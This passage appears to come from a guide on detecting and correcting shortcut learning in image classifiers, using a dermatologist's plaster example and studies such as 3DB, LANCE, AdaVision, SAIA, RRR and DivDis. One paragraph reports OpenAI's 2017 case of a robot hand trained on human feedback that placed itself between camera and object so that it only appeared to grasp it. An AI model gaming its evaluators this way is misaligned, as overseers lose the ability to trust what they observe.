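If we start from the first row, neither change alone affects the output, but both together make the classifier miss the cancer. Alavi warns that a search for shortcuts can therefore stop too early if it counts only changed outputs. The risk would have been visible in the scores, since either change alone lowers the total from 7 to 3.

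### Tests with rendered scenes

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for such tests. The user loads 3D objects and surroundings and chooses what to vary, such as camera position, background or the size of the object in the frame. The program then renders the combinations and records the model's output for each. Leclerc and colleagues tried it on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories.

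Researchers noticed that an image classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Mugs in the ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so they suspected that the classifier relied on the contents. They added a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the mug the same label for every liquid at only 20.7% of the camera positions, and it was most likely to label it "coffee mug" when it held coffee. One person went from the idea to this result in less than a day.

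Across 408 surroundings, the network did best with open skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. This contradicts the obvious guess that it uses the setting as a clue, which would make it do well with mugs in kitchens and badly with mugs in fields. The best backgrounds were plain and the worst were cluttered, which suggests that clutter hurts this network's performance more than an unlikely setting does.

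The combination of size and background mattered here too. The network generally recognised an orange at double size, but not when that larger orange appeared in one brightly lit mountain scene. Testing size and background separately would not have revealed this failure.

But the network responds differently to rendered objects and photographs. It recognised a rendered bowl in an easy pose on a white background only 17.5% of the time, against 84% for ImageNet's photographs of bowls. For mugs, the figures were 13.4% and 42%. If the rendered bowl and mug were empty, the missing food and coffee could explain part of the gap, but a poor 3D model could too. The network did better on the rendered baseball than on photographs of baseballs, recognising them 100% and 66% of the time.

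To test whether the failures also occurred in real photographs, Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes in a studio and photographed them. For each object, they chose five scenes the network had got right and five it had got wrong. The network's result on the photograph matched its result on the rendered scene 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce. A teacher who finds a weakness using rendered scenes should therefore photograph a few real examples before putting much work into fixing it.

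### When the generator changes too much

Generated images make it harder to hold everything else fixed. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked an image generator for "a photo of a plate in the grass" and ran an ImageNet classifier on the results. It recognised only 2% of the plates, which made grass appear to be a severe problem for it.

The real cause was that the generated plates were nearly always empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. Vendrow and colleagues then generated plates that looked more like ImageNet's. Accuracy on these was 90% without grass and 75% with it. When they asked for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and confirmed that the missing food was the cause.

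They made the better plates with a technique called textual inversion. A program takes the training photographs of one category and searches for a new "word", stored as a list of numbers, that leads the generator to produce similar pictures. The generator doesn't change. The user can then put this word into an ordinary request, such as "a photo of a [new word] in the grass".

This still leaves some bad images. Vendrow and colleagues filtered the images with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They set the minimum score for the object so that 80% of the real photographs would pass. Crowd workers found the right object and setting more often in the filtered images than in the unfiltered ones. For an irregular border, the dermatologist would have to do the filtering herself, because a general model's scores are unlikely to match her definition.

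LANCE avoids some of these problems by editing real photographs. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, had one program write a caption for each photograph. A language model then changed one aspect of the caption, such as the background or an adjective, and an image generator changed the photograph to match. They tested four networks on 15 ImageNet categories for which models are known to rely on context. They also had the generator rebuild each photograph without any edit, to check whether its processing alone caused errors. The table gives the percentage of images that each network labelled correctly:

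| Network | Original | Rebuilt, no edit | Random word changed | LANCE edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNext | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The networks did as well on the rebuilt photographs as on the originals, so rebuilding does not explain the fall in accuracy. But editing may have changed the true category of some images. When 15 people checked 50 edited images, they judged that the original label still fitted 95% of the time. If 5% of the labels were wrong, and ResNet-50 would otherwise have got about 80% of those images right, the wrong labels could account for 4 of the 5.8 percentage points it lost. The average fall is therefore weak evidence that the networks rely on context.

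Individual failures are more useful, because a person can look at the images. For example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies, but not after LANCE changed the dogs to schnauzers.

Some image edits changed more than the new caption called for. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the generator also altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles. When it changed "people" to "athletes", their apparent race changed. The job or the sport therefore might not be the reason a model's output changed. Another edit replaced the typewriter in a photograph labelled "space bar" with a stapler, which has no space bar.

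### Letting a person steer

A person who sees each edit can reject the ones that go wrong. Kirchler and colleagues built an interface for checking edits this way. The user starts from a photograph of a face, mixes in features from other faces, such as hair or skin colour, and sees the classifier's score for each result.

They compared these manual edits with automatic ones. A program that added make-up to a face also changed the face's shape and expression, so its effect on a smile classifier was hard to interpret. The manual edits were better, but darkening the skin of one face also slightly enlarged the eyes, which may have affected the output too.

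The interface also worked on flowers. One classifier distinguished black-eyed Susans from sunflowers mainly by the centre of the flower and hardly reacted to the shade of yellow in the petals. The generator needs several thousand training images and works best on standardised pictures. Close-up photographs of moles might be standardised enough, but photographs of a patient's whole back probably wouldn't be.

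Steering by hand can bias the results, because the user sees the score while deciding whether an edit is fair. Someone who expects skin colour to matter may unconsciously keep the edits that confirm this expectation. Kirchler and colleagues accept that confirmation bias can persist. A simple precaution is to approve or reject each edit before looking at its score, and to report how many were rejected.

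AdaVision has the user steer a search through real photographs instead. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, describe how it works:

1. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and the program finds matching pictures in a collection of 5 billion images from the web.
2. The program runs the model on them, and the user marks some of the outputs as right, wrong or off-topic.
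3. The program searches again for pictures that resemble the failures as well as the topic.
4. When the user has explored a topic, a language model suggests others that might be difficult.

Forty people with training in machine learning each did one session with the full tool and one with a plain search. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve people found at least two distinct weaknesses when using the full tool, compared with only one person when using the plain search. For example, participants discovered that a commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. The plain search lacked several of the full tool's features, so the study doesn't show which ones helped.

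Real photographs don't have the artefacts of generated ones, but they differ from one another in many ways at once. A stop sign photographed in snow may also be darker or further away. AdaVision is therefore better at finding failures than at explaining them, though researchers can follow up with a test that changes only one factor. Gao and colleagues warn that the web collection AdaVision searches may not suit specialised images such as medical ones. A clinic could search its own archive instead.

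### Programs that propose the shortcut

All these tools need a person to think of features such as snow, grass or plasters, or at least to recognise them. Recent programs try to do this themselves. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that runs on a language model. SAIA looks at the images that the tested model scores highest, proposes a feature the model may rely on, and makes or edits images to test the idea. After reaching a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the feature. If the scores don't differ as expected, it revises the conclusion and starts again.

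SAIA found that CLIP relied on a classroom background to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, a widely used detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A person still has to decide whether a dependence is harmful, as it clearly is when a detector misses someone crossing the road elsewhere.

Li and colleagues also tested SAIA on 130 models with known, built-in dependences. Each model combined an object detector with a second program that lowered the score when some feature, such as a beach, was missing. These dependences were simpler than most real shortcuts. Over several rounds, SAIA's descriptions became better at predicting the models' scores. For strong dependences, a language model that compared descriptions with the actual dependence chose SAIA's over those of three alternatives 59% to 62% of the time, a modest lead.

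SAIA did much worse when either of two features was enough for a high score. It found both features in 20% of cases for five such models, probably because it stopped after finding one, compared with 80% for five models that required both. If a classifier outputs "benign" for either a plaster or a pen mark, an agent may report only the plaster, and the teacher may think the search is complete.

The agent's self-check also relies on generated images. If pictures of teachers in classrooms differ from other pictures of teachers in another way, such as how the teacher stands, the check can confirm the wrong explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that poor images limit SAIA on rare subjects, and that the language model's learned associations can bias its ideas. SAIA did worse on dependences that run against common associations.

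Alavi's method instead starts by comparing images that the image model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it gets right most confidently. A language model turns the differences into suggestions such as "remove the water", and the program tests each one against a placebo before retraining the image model on edited images. When the program could choose from a library of exact edits, it did better on two of the benchmarks, Waterbirds and UrbanCars, than methods that need people to mark which images contain the shortcut. With edits made entirely by a generator, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. The program therefore has to make a clean edit as well as propose the right shortcut.

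### Training on rendered images

A teacher who wants to train on rendered images can make them either realistic or extremely varied. Tobin and colleagues took the second approach in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), training a network to locate simple objects on a table using rendered scenes with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions. The scenes looked nothing like a real laboratory, but the network couldn't rely on any particular colour or light to locate the object because these changed from image to image. It then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres without training on real photographs.

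Randomisation can therefore remove a shortcut, much as photographing every spice jar in every place does. Alavi shows in a simplified model that randomising only part of the training set weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it.

Realism matters more for subjects such as faces. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Wood and colleagues (2021) rendered 100,000 artificial faces with varied shapes, skin, hair and clothing. Networks trained on them found facial landmarks and divided faces into regions in photographs about as accurately as networks trained on real faces. *DAViD* (2025) extends the approach to whole people and to tasks such as estimating the distance to each pixel. Exact labels are especially valuable for this task because nobody can mark all those distances by hand. *DAViD*'s models match the accuracy of much larger ones that needed far more data and computing.

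Exact labels can still disagree with human ones. A renderer may place the edge of the nose at a fixed line on the 3D face, while annotators put it slightly elsewhere. A network trained on rendered faces then scores lower on a human-labelled test because it follows a different convention. Wood and colleagues trained a second, small network to convert one kind of label into the other. Training that network requires some human labels, so a project that has to match a clinic's own way of outlining moles would still need people to label some images.

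### Bad edits in the training set

The dermatologist could try to remove the plaster shortcut by pasting plasters into half of her malignant photographs. But if the pasted plasters have slightly sharper edges than the real ones, which appear only in benign photographs, the classifier can learn that a real plaster means "benign" and a pasted one means "malignant". It would then do well on her edited images but still miss melanoma in a patient wearing a real plaster.

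She can prevent this by pasting plasters into both categories equally often and leaving out the photographs with real plasters. She should also test the trained model on a few photographs of real plasters next to malignant lesions, even if she has to collect them herself.

A worse error occurs when an edit changes the lesion itself but the old label stays. Alavi calculates how many such errors a simplified model can tolerate. Let p be how often the relevant feature agrees with the label. Let s be how strongly the shortcuts that nobody has edited predict the label when they all point the same way. The model still classifies every combination of shortcuts correctly if the share of bad edits is below

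(p − s) ÷ (2p − 1)

If p is 95% and each remaining shortcut agrees with the label in 80% of training images, the limits are:

| Remaining shortcuts | s | Limit on bad edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 80% | 17% |
| Two | 94% | 1% |

A project that removes one shortcut while two others remain can therefore tolerate hardly any bad edits. In the extreme case of noise-free training data, a single bad edit among 1,000 images eventually made Alavi's simulated model fail completely on images where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. Real networks are more complicated, so these percentages can't be used to set a safe limit for moles, but the pattern is still a good reason to check a random sample of the edits. If a teacher finds no errors in 59 of them, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are bad. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are bad, she needs to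 check about 300 and find no errors.

She can also judge every image before it goes into the training set, as in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025).

Gao and colleagues trained on photographs found with AdaVision instead of edited images. They took 20 photographs for each of 30 difficult topics and continued a model's training on these 600 images. On new photographs of the same topics, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on 600 ordinary photographs of the objects raised accuracy to 82.5%, so about half of the gain came from having more photographs of them.

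They also checked whether the repair had created a new shortcut. The model had often labelled kitchen worktops "microwave", and they had trained it on bananas lying on worktops, so they tested it on real microwaves in kitchens and on 18 other topics of this kind. Average accuracy on these topics didn't fall. The dermatologist could likewise test her repaired classifier on harmless moles with plasters.

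### What the scene or the camera leaves out

A renderer varies only what its author has thought of. If nobody gives the scene a control for tattoos, no number of rendered images will show how the classifier handles them. Written requests have a similar limit because some changes, as Prabhu and colleagues note, are hard to express in words. The novices who forgot to vary the lighting in their photographs would probably forget it in a rendered scene too. Real photographs from a new clinic can reveal such gaps, and so can asking its staff what they see that the test images lack.

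Even an image that contains the right object can mislead the person judging it. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object. People watched short clips from a single camera angle and chose the better attempt, and the program learned from their choices. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. People misjudged these attempts because they couldn't tell from that angle how far the hand was from the object. The model being trained controlled the hand's movements and was not a perception model, which interprets images.

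A teacher who judges rendered images can be misled by the camera angle. A mug seen from the side may be full or empty, and a mole seen from directly above may be flat or raised. OpenAI added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera angle also helps and is easy to add in a rendered scene. The renderer can also calculate the distance between a hand and an object, so nobody has to judge it by eye.

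## Correcting the features a model relies on

By adding plasters to photographs, the dermatologist has confirmed that her classifier treats them as a sign of a benign lesion. Labelling more photographs from the same clinics won't necessarily remove the shortcut, even if every label is right. Suppose, to make the problem as simple as possible, that every benign photograph in the collection shows a plaster and no malignant one does. The table compares a rule that uses the lesion with one that uses the plaster:

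| Lesion | Plaster | In the collection? | Lesion rule | Plaster rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Yes | Yes | Benign | Benign |
| Malignant | No | Yes | Malignant | Malignant |
| Benign | No | No | Benign | Malignant |
| Malignant | Yes | No | Malignant | Benign |

Both rules fit the first two rows, so 10,000 more photographs of those kinds would not distinguish between them. Her real collection is a little better, because half of its benign photographs have no plaster, which rules out the plain plaster rule. It does not rule out the mixed rule "benign if there is a plaster, otherwise judge the lesion", which labels all 2,000 photographs correctly and fails only on a malignant lesion beside a plaster.

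Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built this kind of ambiguity into images of 5 by 5 pixels. In one category, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify the images, but the network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. For the network to learn the other rule, someone had to supply information that the labels didn't contain.

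### Marking what should not matter

In explanatory interactive learning, the teacher corrects the model's displayed reasons as well as its labels. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe a version called CAIPI:

1. The program picks an unlabelled image by active learning.
2. The model predicts its category.
3. An explanation method, in their case LIME, marks the parts of the image that seem to have influenced the prediction.
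4. The teacher checks both. If the category is wrong, she corrects it and can ignore the explanation. If the category is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not matter.
5. For each marked part, the program makes one or more copies of the image in which only that part is different. It may fill the part with random values, for example, or take the same part from another image of that category. The copies keep the label.
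6. The program adds the image and its copies to the training set, retrains the model and starts again.

One correction can therefore produce many training images. If the teacher marks three parts and the program makes five copies for each, it adds 15 images.

Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on pictures of clothing in ten categories. Every picture had a small grey patch in one corner, whose shade depended on the category in training but was random in testing. A network trained without corrections labelled 48% of the test pictures correctly. With one altered copy of each training picture, it got 82% right, and with three it got 85%. The program already had the locations of the patches, so no person marked anything.

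The copies worked well here because the patches' random shades broke the link between shade and category. Replacing plasters with skin isn't enough to correct the dermatologist's mixed rule, because it only produces more benign photographs without a plaster, which the rule also labels correctly. She needs malignant photographs with a plaster added, and CAIPI wouldn't lead her to them, because a malignant photograph contains no plaster for her to mark. Bender and colleagues point out that heatmaps can't highlight the absence of a feature.

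The effect of corrections also depends on the kind of model. Teso and Kersting tried two simple classifiers on the 5 by 5 images. Corrections hardly affected the one that could spread its weight over many pixels and use both rules at once. The other could use only a few features, and it moved towards whichever rule the corrections favoured.

People took part only in a separate study of trust. Seventeen students watched a simulated learner classify images of nine pixels. Without explanations, 35% believed the learner had learned the right rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations settled on the right pixels and fell to 12% when they didn't, although the predictions were the same each time. But the students had been told the rule in advance, so they could spot a wrong explanation more easily than a teacher looking at a photograph. Researchers continue to develop the approach for less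 artificial images, as in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026).

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Instead of making new images, Ross and colleagues change the quantity that training reduces, which programmers call the loss. The teacher gives the program a mask A for an image, with a 1 at each pixel that should not matter and a 0 elsewhere. The loss has three terms:

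L = −Σ ln p + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ w²

- The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct category.
- The second term is the penalty for wrong reasons. Here g is the gradient at a pixel, calculated from the log probabilities added up over all categories. Multiplying by A removes the pixels that the teacher didn't mark.
- The third term is a common penalty on large weights w, which discourages the model from fitting noise.

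The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

A small invented model with two inputs, one for how benign the lesion looks and one for the plaster, shows the effect. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of "benign". For a benign lesion with a plaster, both inputs are 1. One version of the model has a weight of 0.5 for the lesion and 2.5 for the plaster, and another has weights of 3 and 0. Both totals are 3, so both versions give "benign" a probability of 95.3%.

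The dermatologist marks the plaster. For a model like this, g is (1 − 2p) times the plaster weight. For the first candidate, it is −0.905 × 2.5 = −2.26, which squares to 5.12. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.0002, the loss is:

| Candidate | Wrong answers | Wrong reasons | Large weights | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relies mostly on the plaster | 0.0486 | 0.0512 | 0.0013 | 0.1011 |
| Relies on the lesion | 0.0486 | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0504 |

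The second term gives the candidate that uses the lesion a clearly lower loss than the plaster candidate, so training selects it. Without that term, the plaster candidate would have a slightly lower loss (0.0499 against 0.0504) and would be selected instead.

Teams usually choose settings such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out images. That fails if those images contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, as they are for the plaster candidate above. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

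Another test of the penalty used handwritten digits with grey patches like the ones on the clothing pictures. The network labelled 96% of the test digits correctly when there were no patches and 55% when there were. With a mask over every patch in training, it did as well as it had without patches. In the 5 by 5 images, changing the rule the network used required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set. Fifty masks were enough when every training batch included some of the masked images, which is an easy way to save a teacher's time.

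### A biologist corrects a plant-disease model

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to detecting plant disease. They photographed small discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some from plants infected with a fungus, lying on a nutrient gel called agar. They then trained networks to separate healthy discs from diseased ones, using colour photographs and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths.

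The hyperspectral network was 99% accurate, which the researchers found suspicious for such a difficult task. Its heatmaps showed that it identified diseased discs mainly by the agar in the background, even when the leaf had visible spots. A plant biologist reviewed the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers turned her decision into a mask for each image and penalised gradients on the background. They applied the penalty to the network's last grid of image features, which Grad-CAM uses, instead of the pixels.

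They had no test images free of the clue, so they also tested the hyperspectral network with the background replaced by a uniform average value. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for healthy and diseased discs:

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
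| Hyperspectral, average of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The last row is the best evidence that the correction worked. Once the agar lost its usual appearance, the uncorrected network did no better than chance, while the corrected one still got 82%. Accuracy on the original images fell from 99% to 95%, but that isn't a reason to reject the correction, because using the agar still helps a model classify those images. For the colour photographs, no setting of the penalty completely stopped the network from using the background. Schramowski and colleagues suggest that ordinary colours carry less information about the disease, so the network had less to use in place of the agar.

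This study used a real expert's judgement, but the expert only had to give one rule for the whole dataset. The plasters in the dermatologist's photographs are in a different place in each one, so she would have to outline them herself or have a segmentation model do it.

### Six methods compared

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six ways of using corrected explanations. Besides digits and clothing with patches, they used ISIC19, a collection of skin photographs in which coloured patches appear beside some lesions, much like the dermatologist's plasters. The table shows test accuracy:

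| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR, gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G, Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR, penalty based on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP, penalty based on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT, reward for attention to the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
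| CE, altered copies as in CAIPI | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| No patches in the images | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |

The gradient penalty restored accuracy on both artificial datasets to the level that networks reach without patches. Rewarding attention to the right region did not improve accuracy on the clothing images, probably because a network can attend to the garment and still use the patch.

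None of the methods raised accuracy on the skin photographs. That doesn't prove they failed, because the patches were already in the photographs, and nobody knows how accurate a network without the shortcut would be. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect that the photographs contain other shortcuts. These results are still the most relevant ones for a clinic, and they provide no evidence that corrected explanations make diagnoses more accurate.

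### Judging counterexamples

A teacher can also correct a model's reliance on the wrong features without looking at a heatmap. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method by Bender and colleagues, a generator changes an image until the classifier assigns it to another category. The teacher then compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the category has changed.

If the generator changes the classifier's prediction from "malignant" to "benign" by adding something like a plaster, the dermatologist sees that the lesion is still malignant, and the new image goes into the training set labelled "malignant". If the generator makes the lesion itself look benign, she accepts the change. After each round of retraining, the program calculates the share of generated images that she accepts. A rising share suggests that the classifier is relying more on the right feature.

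The user doesn't need to know about the shortcut beforehand. The method can also handle shortcuts that don't occupy a separate part of the image. One of the five datasets contains images of follicles from rat ovaries, which biologists class as primordial or growing by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, so the classifier used size instead. A heatmap would have marked the follicle whether the classifier used size or cell layers. The generator made the follicle bigger or smaller, which a biologist can recognize as the wrong change.

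The table compares average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of category and shortcut. "Best penalty" is RR-ClArC, which penalises a direction in the network's representation that corresponds to the shortcut. The "Last layer" method is explained below.

| Dataset | No correction | Last layer | Best penalty | Judged counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares on a background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
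| Smiling faces, copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells, hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles, size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

In most of these experiments, the judge was a second network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. This gave the method unusually good information, though the competing methods also received perfect information about which images contained the shortcut. A human acted as judge only in a test with the squares, where the task was to tell how bright a square was, and improved the model less than the second network did. When the judge answered at random, the model did no better than guessing, so the benefit came from the judgements and not just from the extra images.

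A person may have to judge thousands of images, and even occasional mistakes can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Alavi tested the effect of such mistakes on composite photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark were both shortcuts. Training on images with changed backgrounds gave 93.4% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst. Worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one from the other category but kept the old label.

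The quality of the generator matters too, because a dermatologist's judgement won't help if the generator can't produce a convincing mole. Bender and colleagues tried three older generators, and two brought no improvement on the squares.

### Retraining the last layer

A deep network computes many features of an image, and its last layer weighs them to produce the output. If the network has learned useful features of lesions but gives the plaster too much weight, it may be enough to refit only the last layer. Deep feature reweighting does this automatically, using a set of images with equal numbers of each combination of category and shortcut.

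If the dermatologist can find 20 photographs of malignant lesions with a plaster, she needs 20 of each of the other three combinations, making 80 in total. Refitting one layer takes little computing, but she has to know what the shortcut is, record which photographs contain it and find examples of the rare combination.

In Alavi's tests, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 92.2% on birds with misleading backgrounds, and from 44.8% to 89.9% on recognising blond hair. It hardly helped with the squares and copyright tags in Bender and colleagues' tests, where only 1,000 images were available and few showed the rare combinations.

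The method also can't add features that the network never learned. Alavi trained one network from scratch on images of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, each more predictive of the label than the animal itself. Retraining only the last layer on edited images gave 19.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. With a pretrained network and the bird photographs, the results were much closer, at 95.7% and 98.2%, so starting from a pretrained network is a sensible precaution.

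### Correcting named concepts and rules

A concept bottleneck model first scores each concept on a list that people have chosen, such as "irregular border" and "several colours". It then calculates the category from these scores alone. If it gives "irregular border" a score of 0.2 but a dermatologist can see that the border is irregular, she can change the score to 1, and the software recalculates the category.

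This corrects the prediction for the photograph in front of her, but the model will make the same mistake again unless it trains on the correction. Somebody also has to label the concepts in the training images, which takes 10,000 labels for five concepts and 2,000 photographs.

A plaster can still affect the prediction even if "plaster" isn't on the list. Suppose the model gives irregular borders a score of 0.71 when there is a plaster and 0.79 when there isn't. A person would read both as "yes", but the second step can treat anything below 0.75 as a sign of a plaster and lower the chance of "malignant". Researchers call this leakage. It can arise when both steps are trained together, because the extra information makes the labels easier to predict.

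Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this particular problem. But the first step could still use the plaster to predict whether the border is irregular, so the dermatologist should also check whether adding a plaster changes any concept scores.

HEPHA, a labelling tool from 2025, has people correct rules as well as labels. It infers the rules from labelled images, and each rule combines visual properties that the software can detect. The user can edit a rule or label more images so the tool revises it. A user could easily spot and delete a rule that includes a plaster, but a rule can't describe an irregular border unless the software can detect one.

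### Choosing between models that disagree

The teacher may not know which features matter until she sees the alternatives. Ross and colleagues train one model, mark the pixels with its largest gradients, and train another with a penalty for relying on those pixels. They repeat this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then compares the models and picks the one with the best explanations. On the digits with grey patches, the second model already did as well as one trained on clean images, although nobody had marked the patches. Some later models, however, relied on the patches again.

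DivDis, by Lee, Yao and Finn, produces the alternatives at the same time. It trains a network with several outputs, called heads, which must all fit the labelled images but differ as much as possible on a set of unlabelled ones. The teacher then labels a few images on which the heads' predictions differ, and the program keeps the head that best matches her labels.

In the example from the table at the start of this section, one head could learn the lesion rule and another the plaster rule. A single label on a photograph of a malignant lesion beside a plaster would then show which rule the dermatologist meant. Ordinary active learning can miss that photograph because all its candidate models may rely on the plaster, whereas DivDis trains the heads to disagree. This works only if the unlabelled collection contains such a photograph. The heads may also differ in some other way, such as how they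 treat lighting, while all still relying on the plaster.

### Rearranging the model's representation

*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp et al., 2025) lets people edit a flat map of how the model represents its images. Each image is a dot coloured by category, with a black border if the model got it wrong. The user can drag single dots or a whole category. The program measures how this changes the categories' centres, their spread and the distances between them, and adds a penalty to the training loss if the model doesn't match these changes. By default, the penalty and the ordinary loss have equal weight.

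Fourteen people used the tool on small everyday photographs and on movement recordings from wearable sensors. They could rearrange the map at four points during training. Some made each category more compact, while others moved the categories apart. Geissler and colleagues report better accuracy and faster training than without the tool, but warn that users can build their own biases into a model.

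The study doesn't show whether the tool can remove a shortcut, because nobody deliberately added one to the data. The tool could even strengthen a shortcut. If the dermatologist drags the benign and malignant dots further apart, the model can separate them by giving the plaster more weight. To prevent this, she would need to see which dots represent images with plasters, and some of those images would need to show malignant lesions.

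### What the teacher has to supply

| Method | What the teacher must know | Work | Feedback in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAIPI | Which highlighted parts are irrelevant | Marking parts of each queried image | Simulated from known patches |
| Penalty on wrong reasons | Where the irrelevant regions are | Masks for some or all images | Known masks, or one biologist's rule |
| Judged counterexamples | What defines the category | Judging each generated image | Mostly a second network |
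| Last-layer retraining | What the shortcut is | Finding and labelling every combination | Existing group labels |
| Concept bottleneck | Which concepts matter | Labelling every concept in the training images | Usually existing concept labels |
| DivDis | The right label for disputed images | A few labels and an unlabelled collection | Existing labels |
| HILL | How the categories should be arranged | Rearranging dots during training | 14 people |

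The scores for how well these methods remove shortcuts therefore come almost entirely from simulated feedback. They measure how well a method works when it is given good corrections, but they don't measure whether a busy dermatologist would provide them.

Friedrich and colleagues simulated poor corrections by using masks that covered only part of each patch. With these masks, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on the digits by 19.6 points, almost as much as the 19.9 points from complete masks. Training on altered copies raised it by only 6.7 points, down from 20 with complete masks, because part of the patch remained in every copy. The penalty also needed only a few dozen masks, considerably fewer than altered copies did. It is therefore the better first choice for a teacher with little time, if her software supports it.

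They also supplied arbitrary masks as a check. CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits with these masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so its improvement hardly depended on what the masks marked. A project can run the same test by shuffling its masks between images. If the model improves just as much, the teacher's knowledge isn't causing the improvement.

### A better heatmap with the same reliance

Training on a heatmap can change the heatmap without changing the behaviour it is supposed to show. In the earlier two-pixel example, the plaster's gradient was 0 even though the score depended mostly on the plaster. A gradient penalty on that photograph would also be 0, so it would not reduce the model's reliance on the plaster.

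Friedrich and colleagues' skin photographs show a related problem. The table gives the strength of each heatmap on the coloured patches, as a percentage:

| Training | Gradient heatmap | Grad-CAM | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |

With the Grad-CAM penalty, Grad-CAM hardly marks the patches any more, but LIME still does. A teacher who checked only the Grad-CAM heatmap would think the problem was solved.

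The penalty can still change what a network relies on. It lowered the scores in the other two heatmaps as well, and on the artificial datasets accuracy recovered when the patches had random shades, which couldn't have happened if the networks had still depended on the patches. LIME gave the patches on the digits a score of 32.1% even after the gradient penalty had restored full accuracy, so a bright patch in a heatmap doesn't prove that the network still relies on it either. The dermatologist can find out whether the model still relies on plasters by pasting them into new photographs again and counting how many outputs change.

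*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes classifiers that continue to use visual cues even after the cues are removed from the image. When the researchers tried to correct this inside the network, they had more success with backgrounds than with single objects, whose traces are more mixed up with those of nearby features. A plaster is more like a single object than a background.

### When another shortcut takes over

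Removing one shortcut may make a model rely more on others. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 conference paper, described this problem and introduced UrbanCars, a set of car images with two controlled shortcuts: the background and an object near the car. Alavi used UrbanCars to test a common method that retrains a model with extra weight on the images it first got wrong. The method closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the gap caused by misleading objects to 16.4 points.

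Alavi's bird photographs show the same effect in both directions:

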